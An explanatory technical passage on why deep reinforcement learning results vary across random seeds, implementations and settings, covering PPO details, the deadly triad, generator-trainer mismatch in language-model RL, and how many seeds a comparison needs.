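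For language models, a program can generate new problems and their answers, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic. This rules out memorised answers, provided the generator can produce far more problems than the model will encounter. The model may still learn patterns in the generated problems, which might always use whole numbers or never include irrelevant information. Tasks are also easier to generate for arithmetic and logic puzzles, where a program can reliably compute the answer, than for legal advice.

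A test set from the same generator as the training levels can show whether the agent has memorised those levels, but it can miss a shortcut that works in both sets. Changing one feature at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and Blüml and colleagues did with Pong, can expose the shortcut. Such tests lose their value if developers start training on them, and Blüml and colleagues warn that agents could overfit to the test variations too.

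## Why identical runs end differently

The laser-tag players in the previous section came from five training runs that differed only in their random seed, yet each run produced players with different habits. The seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the actions the agent samples. Changing the seed can also affect whether an agent learns anything.

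Irpan saw this on a very simple task, balancing a pendulum upright. The agent observes three numbers and outputs one, the turning force, and its reward rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical. After fixing the bugs in his code, he trained ten agents with the same settings but different random seeds, and three of them failed. He also points to a published chart for HalfCheetah with a sparser reward, where about a quarter of the runs earned almost no reward.

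Irpan writes that if his supervised learning code did no better than chance 30% of the time, he would be very confident that it had a bug. In reinforcement learning, he can't tell whether the cause is a bug, poor settings or bad luck. His ten runs show that such failures happen, but they are too few to show how often, because three failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

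### Two groups of five

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, showed that averaging over several seeds doesn't necessarily solve the problem. They tuned the settings of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and used it to train ten HalfCheetah agents with different seeds. They then split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group.

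The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.18). The team also tested DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, but couldn't get stable results on either task.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the same HalfCheetah comparison. The two papers share several authors and give identical test statistics, so they probably report one experiment rather than independent results.

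The p-value is also hard to take literally. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so a sound test would find a difference this extreme in only about one random split in 600. The researchers may have been unlucky, or the test may have treated neighbouring points on a learning curve as independent evidence. The difference between the curves is still a warning, because papers commonly reported only five runs.

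### A hundred runs of each task

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) collected enough runs to show the whole range of outcomes. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds per algorithm on each task, for a total of 11,800 runs. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run lasted 1 million.

They define a run's performance as its average return over all its episodes, from the first to the last. To measure how much performance varies between runs, they take the range that covers the middle 90% of runs and divide it by the range of possible scores:

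$$\text{spread} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

P₉₅ and P₅ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of performance. If a task's scores go from 0 to 1,000 and the middle 90% of runs fall between 300 and 800, the spread is 50%. For the 11 tasks without known limits, the researchers used the highest and lowest returns in their own experiments.

More familiar statistics can hide failures. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560, although no run scores near that. The standard deviation is 367, so a chart that shades one standard deviation either side of the mean covers 193 to 927 and leaves out all 30 failures. The standard error, which many papers shade instead, is only 37. It measures how precisely the researchers know the mean, so it shrinks as they add runs, even if 30% of the runs keep failing. Tanaka and Mahmood's measure of spread is 80%.

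They found this pattern on the pendulum swing-up task, where about 30% of PPO runs failed and fell outside the range covered by the standard deviation. (Irpan had the same failure rate, but with a different algorithm and a different version of the task, so the match is a coincidence.) On other tasks the results were skewed, with a long tail of unusually good or bad runs. A statistical test rejected the bell-shaped normal distribution for about 68% of the combinations of algorithm and task.

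For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood ran three supervised learning tasks 100 times each: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs and detecting objects in larger ones. No run failed, the accuracy curves almost coincided, and the researchers took the largest spread, 5%, as a rough standard for acceptable variation. The digits are a weak test because nearly every network gets almost all of them right, which leaves little room for variation. Object detection is much harder, but its results were also nearly identical from run to run.

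The researchers then added the planning agent TD-MPC2 and its predecessor, TD-MPC. They compared all four algorithms on the 48 tasks scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Algorithm | Steps per run | Spread over the whole run | Spread over the last 100,000 steps | Median performance | Tasks hardly learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 33.4% | 28.9% | 26 |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.4% | 24 |
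| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 39.8% | 17 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 17.5% | 40.7% | 19 |

The last column gives the number of tasks on which even a run at the 95th percentile scored below 200. When every run fails, the spread is close to zero, which would make a failing algorithm look reliable. The spread columns therefore cover only the 21 tasks that all four algorithms could learn to some extent.

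An average over a whole run penalises slow learners, so some of the spread could come from runs that start learning late and then catch up. This is probably not the main explanation, since PPO and SAC varied even more over the last 100,000 steps of training. TD-MPC had the smallest spread, but it was still more than twice the 5% that Tanaka and Mahmood consider reasonable. The newer TD-MPC2 varied more than TD-MPC.

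On five Atari games with sticky actions, DQN and Rainbow had similar spreads between runs, at 17.4% and 14.3%, even though Rainbow's 5th-percentile performance was well above DQN's 95th on average across the games. In this comparison, Rainbow largely raised scores without making runs much more alike. Better algorithms in the eight years since Irpan's essay could have done the same.

### How small differences grow

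A seed controls several kinds of random choice. To separate them, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone first built a version of DQN with no uncontrolled randomness (*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Five runs on the Atari game Breakout gave identical results. They then let one source of randomness vary at a time, with five runs of 20 million steps for each. The table gives the final scores.

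| What varied between runs | Average score | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Batches drawn from the replay buffer | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |

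Rounding can make identical runs differ. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. The processor rounds after each addition, so the order can affect the last digits of the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1.

The differences in a network are usually far smaller than that, and the agents behaved identically for tens of thousands of steps. Eventually, two actions have almost equal value estimates, and a tiny difference changes which one the agent picks. The agent then sees a different screen, stores different experience and trains on different data, which makes the agents more likely to choose different actions again. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect.

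The exact ranking of the sources is less reliable, because each figure comes from only five runs. The researchers found no significant difference between the variation from initial weights and that from exploration. When they scored each run by its best network instead of its last, the variation from replay batches rose from 6.7% to 21.5%. The sticky-actions figure is also hard to compare with the others, because sticky actions make the game harder and the average score was much lower.

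Supervised training also has random initial weights, random batches and rounding, but its data stays the same whatever the network does. Irpan's theory that early luck decides later learning depends on the agent's behavior affecting its data. Luck alone could then produce two separate groups of runs. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in each episode until its first success, about 30% of runs will have no success after 1,200 episodes. These runs will have learned nothing, while the rest will have had at least one success to learn from.

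Doubling the length of training would cut the share of failures to 9% if the unsuccessful agents kept exploring as before. But they may repeat the same poor actions more often as training continues, and the loss of plasticity described earlier can leave them less able to learn from a late success. Luck in reaching a first success can't explain why Irpan's pendulum runs ended differently, however, because the reward gave the agent useful feedback at every step.

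Learning from a fixed dataset removes the feedback between policy and data, but algorithms can still be sensitive to their settings. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained four algorithms on recorded data from simulated robots, trying 64 combinations of two settings for each. On one maze task, 59% of the combinations brought the algorithm QRL to within a tenth of its best success rate, compared with 3% for GCIQL. These results measure sensitivity to settings, not how much of the variation between seeds would disappear with fixed data.

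### Value estimates that feed on themselves

Bootstrapping, which means training the network on targets that contain its own estimates, can also make training unstable. These estimates can grow without limit when bootstrapping is combined with off-policy learning and function approximation (estimating values with shared weights instead of a table). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the "deadly triad".

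The smallest example has two states and a single weight w. The first state has a feature of 1, so its estimated value is w. The second has a feature of 2, so its estimate is 2w. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The agent trains again and again on a step from the first state to the second. With learning rate α, each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\,\big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]$$

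If γ is above 0.5, the number in square brackets is greater than 1, and the error grows. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, and 100 updates turn a weight of 1 into about 11,500. Each update that moves the first estimate up toward its target also raises the target by almost twice as much.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

- With a table, training the first estimate leaves the second alone, so the first settles at 0.99 times the second.
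- Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return of zero, and each update shrinks the weight by 10%.
- With on-policy data, the agent also trains on the step out of the second state. If that step ends the episode, its target is zero and its update multiplies the weight by 1 − 4α, or 0.6. One update of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.66, so the error shrinks.

In this example, the weight grows only if the agent trains on the first step at least six times as often as on the second. That can't happen when an agent learns from its own current behaviour, because every visit to the first state leads to the second, but it can happen with off-policy data. DQN's frozen target network would only slow the growth. Between refreshes, the weight would approach 1.98 times its frozen value, so each refresh could nearly double the error.

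DQN has all three ingredients and still usually learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) investigated why by training many variants of DQN on Atari games. DQN limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so with γ at 0.99 no true value can exceed 100. The value estimates didn't grow without limit, but in many runs they rose above 100, which the researchers call soft divergence. Using a separate target network made this less common.

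Estimates can also be too high without diverging. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the network's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The target uses the higher estimate, which is 1 three times out of four and -1 otherwise, so the target is too high by 0.5 on average. Which actions the network overrates depends partly on its initial weights and the batches it draws, so two runs can start by choosing different overrated actions.

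But the triad can't be the main explanation for all the variation between seeds. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, PPO varied more than SAC, even though PPO isn't off-policy and SAC combines all three ingredients.

### Small changes with large effects

A small change to a policy can do more damage than a similar change to an image classifier, because a policy's mistakes affect everything that follows. Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps. With a 0.01% chance of falling at each step, its average return is about 950. If an update raises that chance to 1%, the average return drops to about 100. A classifier whose error rate rises from 0.01% to 1% still gets 99% of its images right.

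In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn and colleagues (2023) took policies for simulated robots from different points in training and examined the returns that could follow a single further update. Popular algorithms often passed through what the researchers call noisy neighbourhoods, where one update could lead to a wide range of returns, including very low ones. Two policies with similar returns could differ greatly in how easily an update ruined them. The researchers also found ways to move a policy to a more stable neighbourhood, so some of this fragility is avoidable.

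Nagarajan and colleagues saw similar jumps within a single run with all randomness removed. They tested their agent on Breakout every 250,000 steps, and its score from the same starting position rose and fell sharply between tests. A run's final score therefore depends partly on when training stops.

Brief drops like these can't explain most of the spread that Tanaka and Mahmood measured, because each run's score is an average over many episodes. A run has to perform badly for a long time to end up near the bottom of their distribution.

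### Runs that fail early

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2022), Bjorck and colleagues looked for the cause of such persistent failures in an actor-critic agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. They found that a few runs that learned nothing were an important source of the variation, and that neither unlucky initial weights nor unlucky early exploration caused these failures. This is evidence against the simplest version of Irpan's theory, at least for this agent, although it doesn't rule out luck later in training.

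One cause they did find was numerical. The agent's network ends with a function called tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 so it can serve as a joint command. Its slope is 0.42 when the input is 1, but only 0.0002 when the input is 5. If the inputs grow large early in training, the agent pushes its joints as hard as it can and receives almost no gradient to correct this. Irpan's spinning Reacher arm had a similar problem, though he blamed the initial weights.

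Of the simple remedies Bjorck and colleagues tried, the most effective was rescaling the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed length, so that growth in those outputs doesn't increase the inputs to tanh. Together with other changes, this cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than two thirds.

Tanaka and Mahmood tested layer normalisation and the same rescaling on PPO and SAC. They tracked median performance as well as the spread, since a change that made every run fail would also reduce the spread. With PPO, normalisation generally narrowed the spread or raised performance, and combining the two methods worked especially well. With SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or increased.

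This result is somewhat surprising, because SAC is closer than PPO to the agent that Bjorck and colleagues studied. Tanaka and Mahmood's agents observed joint positions and velocities instead of images, so fewer of their failures may have had this cause. Tanaka and Mahmood also kept each algorithm's default settings, and normalisation might help SAC more with settings chosen to suit it.

### Repeating a run exactly

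A fixed seed doesn't always make a run repeatable. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines. The learning curves matched at first, then diverged. The machines had different graphics processors, operating systems and software versions, any of which could have changed the rounding.

Robot simulators can add their own randomness. The agent and the simulator are often separate programs that exchange messages, and a message may arrive a few simulation steps late. The agent's action then applies to a situation that has already changed, and the delay differs from run to run. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) avoids this by running both in one program, which advances the physics only after the agent has chosen its action.

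To test their system, the researchers trained PPO five times with the same seed to make a simulated drone hover. The five networks had identical weights at all ten checkpoints over 500,000 steps. With five different seeds, no checkpoints matched, and the final return varied by 7% around its average. They kept the hardware the same throughout and claim exact repeatability only for agents that receive the drone's position and motion, not for those that use simulated cameras.

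Exact repetition makes it much easier to find a bug, because a researcher can change one line of code and know that any difference comes from that change. It doesn't make the algorithm more reliable, since a seed that led to failure once will lead to it every time. Someone who only needs one good policy in a simulator can train with several seeds and keep the best result. Researchers can't control friction, sensor noise or wear on a physical robot the way they control a seed. Nagarajan and colleagues hope that fixing only some of the random choices would still reduce the variation on robots, but their evidence comes from five runs per condition in one Atari game.

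## Sensitivity to code details and settings

Two programs can implement the same published algorithm with the same settings and still train very different agents. Henderson and colleagues tested three public implementations of TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, on simulated robots. They ran each implementation with five random seeds for 2 million steps. The table gives the average final return.

| Version of TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
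|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

Variation between seeds is too small to explain the gap of more than 1,700 in HalfCheetah returns, where the standard errors are between 140 and 317. The Baselines version matched the original on Hopper, so it isn't simply broken.

Implementations of the same algorithm can still perform very differently. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three beat the human score in half of their runs, and the other two in fewer than 15%. The paper also repeated a published experiment with a different implementation of DDPG, which reversed two of the three outcomes tested. It found 23 papers that had treated implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable.

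The differences in the code can look trivial. In a smaller test with DQN, Hundal and colleagues found that one library starts reducing random exploration immediately, while another waits until much later. One of the two libraries also fills in missing frames with copies, while the other uses zeros.

### The PPO objective

PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes several passes over it. For each recorded action, it compares the action's new probability with its probability when the agent took it:

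$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where Â is the estimated advantage and ε is often 0.2. Suppose the agent took an action with a probability of 50% and it turned out well. The objective rises with the action's probability up to 60% and is flat beyond that, so there is nothing to gain from going further. If the action turned out badly, the objective goes flat below 40%. The "min" means that clipping doesn't apply when the policy has moved the wrong way, so training can still correct it.

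However, a flat objective doesn't keep the policy within the limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that ρ is exactly 1 at the start of each round, so clipping has no effect on the first update. A large update can push the probability well past 60%, and a gradient of zero won't bring it back. In their experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit, although the policy's average change stayed small with well-chosen settings. How far the policy moves therefore depends partly on factors outside the formula, such as the learning rate.

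Network size also affects results. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, each round of training changed the policy about 33 times as much on average, measured by KL divergence. The return fell from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah and from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper. OpenAI's version of DDPG did better on HalfCheetah with the larger policy network, so a researcher who used that network for both algorithms would have concluded that PPO did not work.

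### What a paper may leave out

OpenAI's PPO code contains many steps that the PPO paper omits or barely describes. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020) measured the effects of many of these steps by training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 choices.

| Detail | What the code does | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
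| Observation scaling | Shifts and rescales each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Crucial on four of five robots |
| Value scaling | Does the same for the critic's targets | Crucial on two robots, harmful on one |
| Advantage normalisation | Gives the advantages in each small batch mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Little |
| Initialisation | Shrinks the policy network's last layer, so early actions are close to zero | Raised the Humanoid score by 66% |
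| Learning-rate decay | Lowers the learning rate steadily to zero | Small, except for 15% on Ant |
| Time limits | Treats a run that the clock cut off as unfinished | None, with limits of 1,000 steps |

The effect of initialisation surprised the researchers, because papers rarely mention it. Initialisation probably matters because a policy whose first actions are extreme, like that of Irpan's spinning Reacher arm, starts by collecting poor experience.

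The time-limit detail matters because most simulators stop a run after a fixed number of steps, even if the robot could continue. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so continuing forever is worth 100. If the code treats the cut-off as a real ending, the target for the last step is 1. The robot's position and speed may be the same as in the middle of a run, where the target is close to 100, so the critic trains on conflicting targets for the same input. The fix is to add the critic's estimate of the later rewards to the last step's target. With a limit of 1,000 steps, few steps are close enough to the end for the mistake to matter much.

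Reward scaling affects training even though multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. It changes the size of the critic's errors, and so the size of its updates. When Henderson and colleagues multiplied HalfCheetah's rewards by less than 0.01, DDPG failed to learn. The effect of other multipliers varied from task to task. PPO's code avoids a fixed multiplier by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted total of rewards.

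*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), from the ICLR Blog Track, lists the details a programmer needs to reproduce OpenAI's PPO results. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari, nine to robots, and six to networks with memory or unusual sets of actions. One detail, missing from the PPO paper, is a constant of 0.00001 in the optimiser. Another is dividing pixel values by 255, without which the first update changes the policy drastically. The guide also keeps OpenAI's incorrect handling of time limits to match the original implementation.

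Even "OpenAI's PPO" refers to several versions of the code. The guide lists Breakout scores of 275 for the version in the paper, 114 for a 2018 revision and 409 for the final one.

### Algorithm or accessories?

PPO is well regarded partly because it outperformed TRPO. To find out why it did, Engstrom and colleagues tested the update steps of both algorithms, each with and without the implementation details in PPO's code, using at least 80 agents for each result.

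| Update step | PPO's details? | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the full PPO beats plain TRPO by 470 points. Switching to PPO's update step contributes 99 of those points, and adding the code details contributes the other 371. On Walker2d, the switch alone slightly lowers the score. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the code details are responsible for most of PPO's advantage, and the results in the table support this conclusion.

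"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" also says that the choice between TRPO and PPO has no significant effect once both have the code details. That is too strong, because TRPO with the details clearly beats PPO on Humanoid. Tuning may partly explain the gap, since the researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set.

They also removed clipping from PPO. After a separate search for its best code details, the unclipped version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831, which is worse than PPO on Walker2d but similar on the other two. Andrychowicz and colleagues, however, found that PPO's objective was the best of those they compared on four of the five robots, while two objectives with no limit on how far the policy moves did worst on all five. The results are compatible if careful tuning can keep updates small without clipping, and clipping helps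 most when the tuning is less careful.

Two studies disagree about which activation function works best. Henderson and colleagues found that networks usually did best with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, or a close variant. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that tanh did best and ReLU did worst. Both teams used simulated robots, but most of their other settings differed, and the effect of one setting depends on the others.

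This makes it hard to test choices properly. Changing one choice at a time can give misleading results, but changing all of them at random usually produces agents that learn almost nothing. If each of 50 choices has a 10% chance of ruining training, only 0.5% of random combinations avoid every bad one. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore varied small groups of related choices and kept the rest at values known to work. Their recommendations are a good starting point for similar robots, but may not hold for Atari games or language models.

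### Why bugs hide

When Irpan joined Google Brain, he set out to reproduce NAF, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. He expected this to take two or three weeks because he had experience with deep reinforcement learning and the paper's first author, an intern there, could answer questions. It took six weeks because of several software bugs.

The bugs were hard to find because a broken agent looks much like an unlucky one. Suppose correct code fails on 30% of seeds, as Irpan's did on the pendulum task, and code with a certain bug fails on 80%. A programmer who thinks a bug is as likely as not runs five seeds, and three fail. The probability of a bug is now

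$$\frac{0.8^3 \times 0.2^2}{0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 + 0.3^3 \times 0.7^2} \approx 61\%$$

so five training runs have told the programmer very little. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote that he too had needed about six weeks to get a policy gradient program, written from scratch, to work half the time on a range of problems.

Some bugs don't cause failure. An agent with the wrong time-limit handling still learns to walk, and its programmer may never suspect a bug. Hundal and colleagues recommend comparing scores with a trusted implementation on many tasks because this can expose such errors. They also had to read the source code to find the causes.

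### Settings that don't transfer

Settings that work well for one task can work poorly for another. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that scaling the critic's targets was crucial for HalfCheetah but significantly harmed performance on Walker2d, and that the best width for the policy network depended on the robot. They advise tuning the discount factor separately for each task.

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Adkins and colleagues, measures how much an algorithm depends on tuning its settings for each task. It subtracts the algorithm's average score when all tasks share the same settings from its average when each task has its own best settings. For example, if settings X score 90 on one task and 40 on another, while settings Y score 50 and 80, tuning for each task gives an average of 85. Either X or Y alone gives 65, so the sensitivity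 is 20. Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to variants of PPO with different kinds of normalisation and found that some variants that appeared to improve performance also relied more on tuning.

Tuning can also inflate results without improving the agent. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings that are all equally good, with a true average score of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100 between seeds. If each setting is run with three seeds, the best setting's average score will be about 1,130 by luck alone. Anyone who reruns that setting with new seeds will get about 1,000 on average.

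*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) showed that settings chosen on one group of random seeds can do noticeably worse on others. It recommends choosing settings with one group of seeds and reporting results from another, much as supervised learning keeps test data separate. It also found that automatic search tools usually found better settings than manual tuning, with less computation.

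Heavy tuning isn't unavoidable. DreamerV3 used a single configuration for more than 150 tasks, largely because it rescales rewards, observations and returns internally.

### Two programs, one language model

Reinforcement learning for language models inherited these problems. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) examines OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from human preferences and again finds important details that people often overlook. Training today's reasoning models adds a new difficulty, because developers usually run the model in two separate programs, one that generates answers as fast as possible and another that computes the updates.

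The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model use the same weights, but they round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer updates, which makes the data off-policy even when the developer believes it is fresh.

The differences accumulate over a long answer. If the log-probability of each token is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the errors over 10,000 tokens typically add up to about 1, and the probability of the whole answer is off by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors all have the same sign, an error of only 0.001 per token adds up to 10, putting the probability off by a factor of 22,000.

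Training may look healthy for hundreds of steps before it collapses. The gap between the two programs' probabilities widens, the gradients spike, and the reward plunges. A developer who doesn't compare the two programs' probabilities may mistake this for entropy collapse or a bad learning rate and change the wrong thing.

One remedy is to correct for the gap. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2025, multiplies each token's update by

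$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}}{\pi_{\text{generator}}},\ C\right)$$

If the generator picks a token twice as often as the trainer would, that token gets half the weight. The cap C prevents a few tokens with very large ratios from dominating the update, but it introduces a small bias. Other methods discard tokens or whole answers when the two programs assign them probabilities that differ too much.

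Developers can also shrink the gap itself. Qi and colleagues (2025) switched from BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, to the older FP16. Near 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart and FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so FP16's rounding errors are eight times smaller. But FP16 covers a much narrower range of numbers, so training needs extra scaling to keep small gradients from becoming zero.

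In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, went further and made the two programs compute identical probabilities. In its experiment, training was then stable without correction. When the probabilities differed, uncorrected training collapsed partway through, but training with importance weights stayed stable. Making the probabilities identical requires special software, which made generation considerably slower.

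The gap is especially troublesome in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network and greatly change its probability. One 2025 fix records which sub-networks the generator chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. Another, GSPO, replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length. Verma credits GSPO with stopping the collapse that token-level ratios cause in these models. Verma also describes how compressing the generator's weights to save memory changed which sub-networks it used in the middle of an answer. After any change that speeds up generation, Verma first checks how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the uncompressed model.

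### A bias towards long wrong answers

A single division in the loss can also change what a model learns. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. If an answer has L tokens and an advantage of Â, each token's update is weighted by Â/L.

When an answer's advantage is divided evenly among its tokens, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gives each token a weight of −0.01 if it is 100 tokens long, but −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only one-tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, it reinforces the tokens of short ones more strongly. So a model that often fails can drift towards rambling, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

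Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides by a constant instead of by L. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that gave extra weight to questions the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong. With these changes, wrong answers stayed shorter and accuracy held up. So some of the growth in answer length that developers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning was probably a side effect of the formula. The longer answers may also have added to the growing cost of training that Ord described.

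### Which choices change the ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) examines many of these choices together, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted each training run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Choices that change only B or C_mid affect how quickly a model improves, while those that change A affect how good it can become.

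Most of the details tested, including how to average the loss, how to normalise advantages and which problems to show when, mainly affected how fast the model learned. The type of loss and the numerical precision changed the ceiling on its performance. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which narrows the numerical gap between generator and trainer, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models, larger batches and longer answers also raised it, although longer answers slowed early progress.

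The recipe that leads in a short test can therefore be the worse choice for a long run. Suppose two recipes start at 0.2 with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.6 and gets halfway there after 3,000. The first leads by 0.35 to 0.30 after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails by 0.49 to 0.55 after 20,000.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained an eight-billion-parameter model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Repeated runs of the recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

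The predictions are for new mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, so they don't show that performance on other tasks is equally predictable. They also apply only to runs that stay stable, because a curve fitted to the stable part of a run doesn't predict a later collapse.

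## How many runs a result needs, and which results held up

Suppose 30% of an algorithm's training runs fail, as they did in Irpan's pendulum experiment. A team that trains five agents has a 17% chance of seeing no failures and a 16% chance of seeing three or more. Two careful teams can therefore report opposite results for the same algorithm. Yet *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017 used five seeds or fewer.

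Colas and his co-authors ran the same implementation of DDPG on HalfCheetah in two groups of five seeds, then compared the groups as if they were different algorithms. One group came out ahead with a p-value of 0.031, which passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. At that threshold, a test comparing two equally good algorithms will find a false difference one time in 20, so a paper that makes 20 independent comparisons of this kind has a 64% chance of reporting at least one difference that doesn't exist.

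### Choosing the number of seeds

A test can also miss a real difference. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and a power analysis calculates how many runs are needed to reach a chosen power.

Suppose the true average scores of two algorithms differ by Δ, and each algorithm's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. With n seeds per algorithm, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

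$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Verma applies this formula to language-model training, where scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Almost nobody trains a language model that many times, and Verma admits that most of the project's own 2-point gains came from too few runs.

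With five seeds per arm, the chance of detecting a true 2-point gain is about 10%. The measured gain would have to exceed 6 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true gain at least threefold. This is one reason published improvements tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, both algorithms have the same spread, and their average scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The σ in the formula must be the spread between complete training runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of a single run or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions.

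Researchers usually have to estimate σ from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues did this for two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905. Welch's t-test, which allows the two spreads to differ, gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated from a power analysis that the test would miss a difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs and 19% with ten. They then ran ten of each and got a p-value of 0.0037.

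A small pilot study can also mislead, because it tends to underestimate the spread of results. In one of their examples, an unlucky pilot of five runs would lead a researcher to plan seven runs per algorithm when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula requires.

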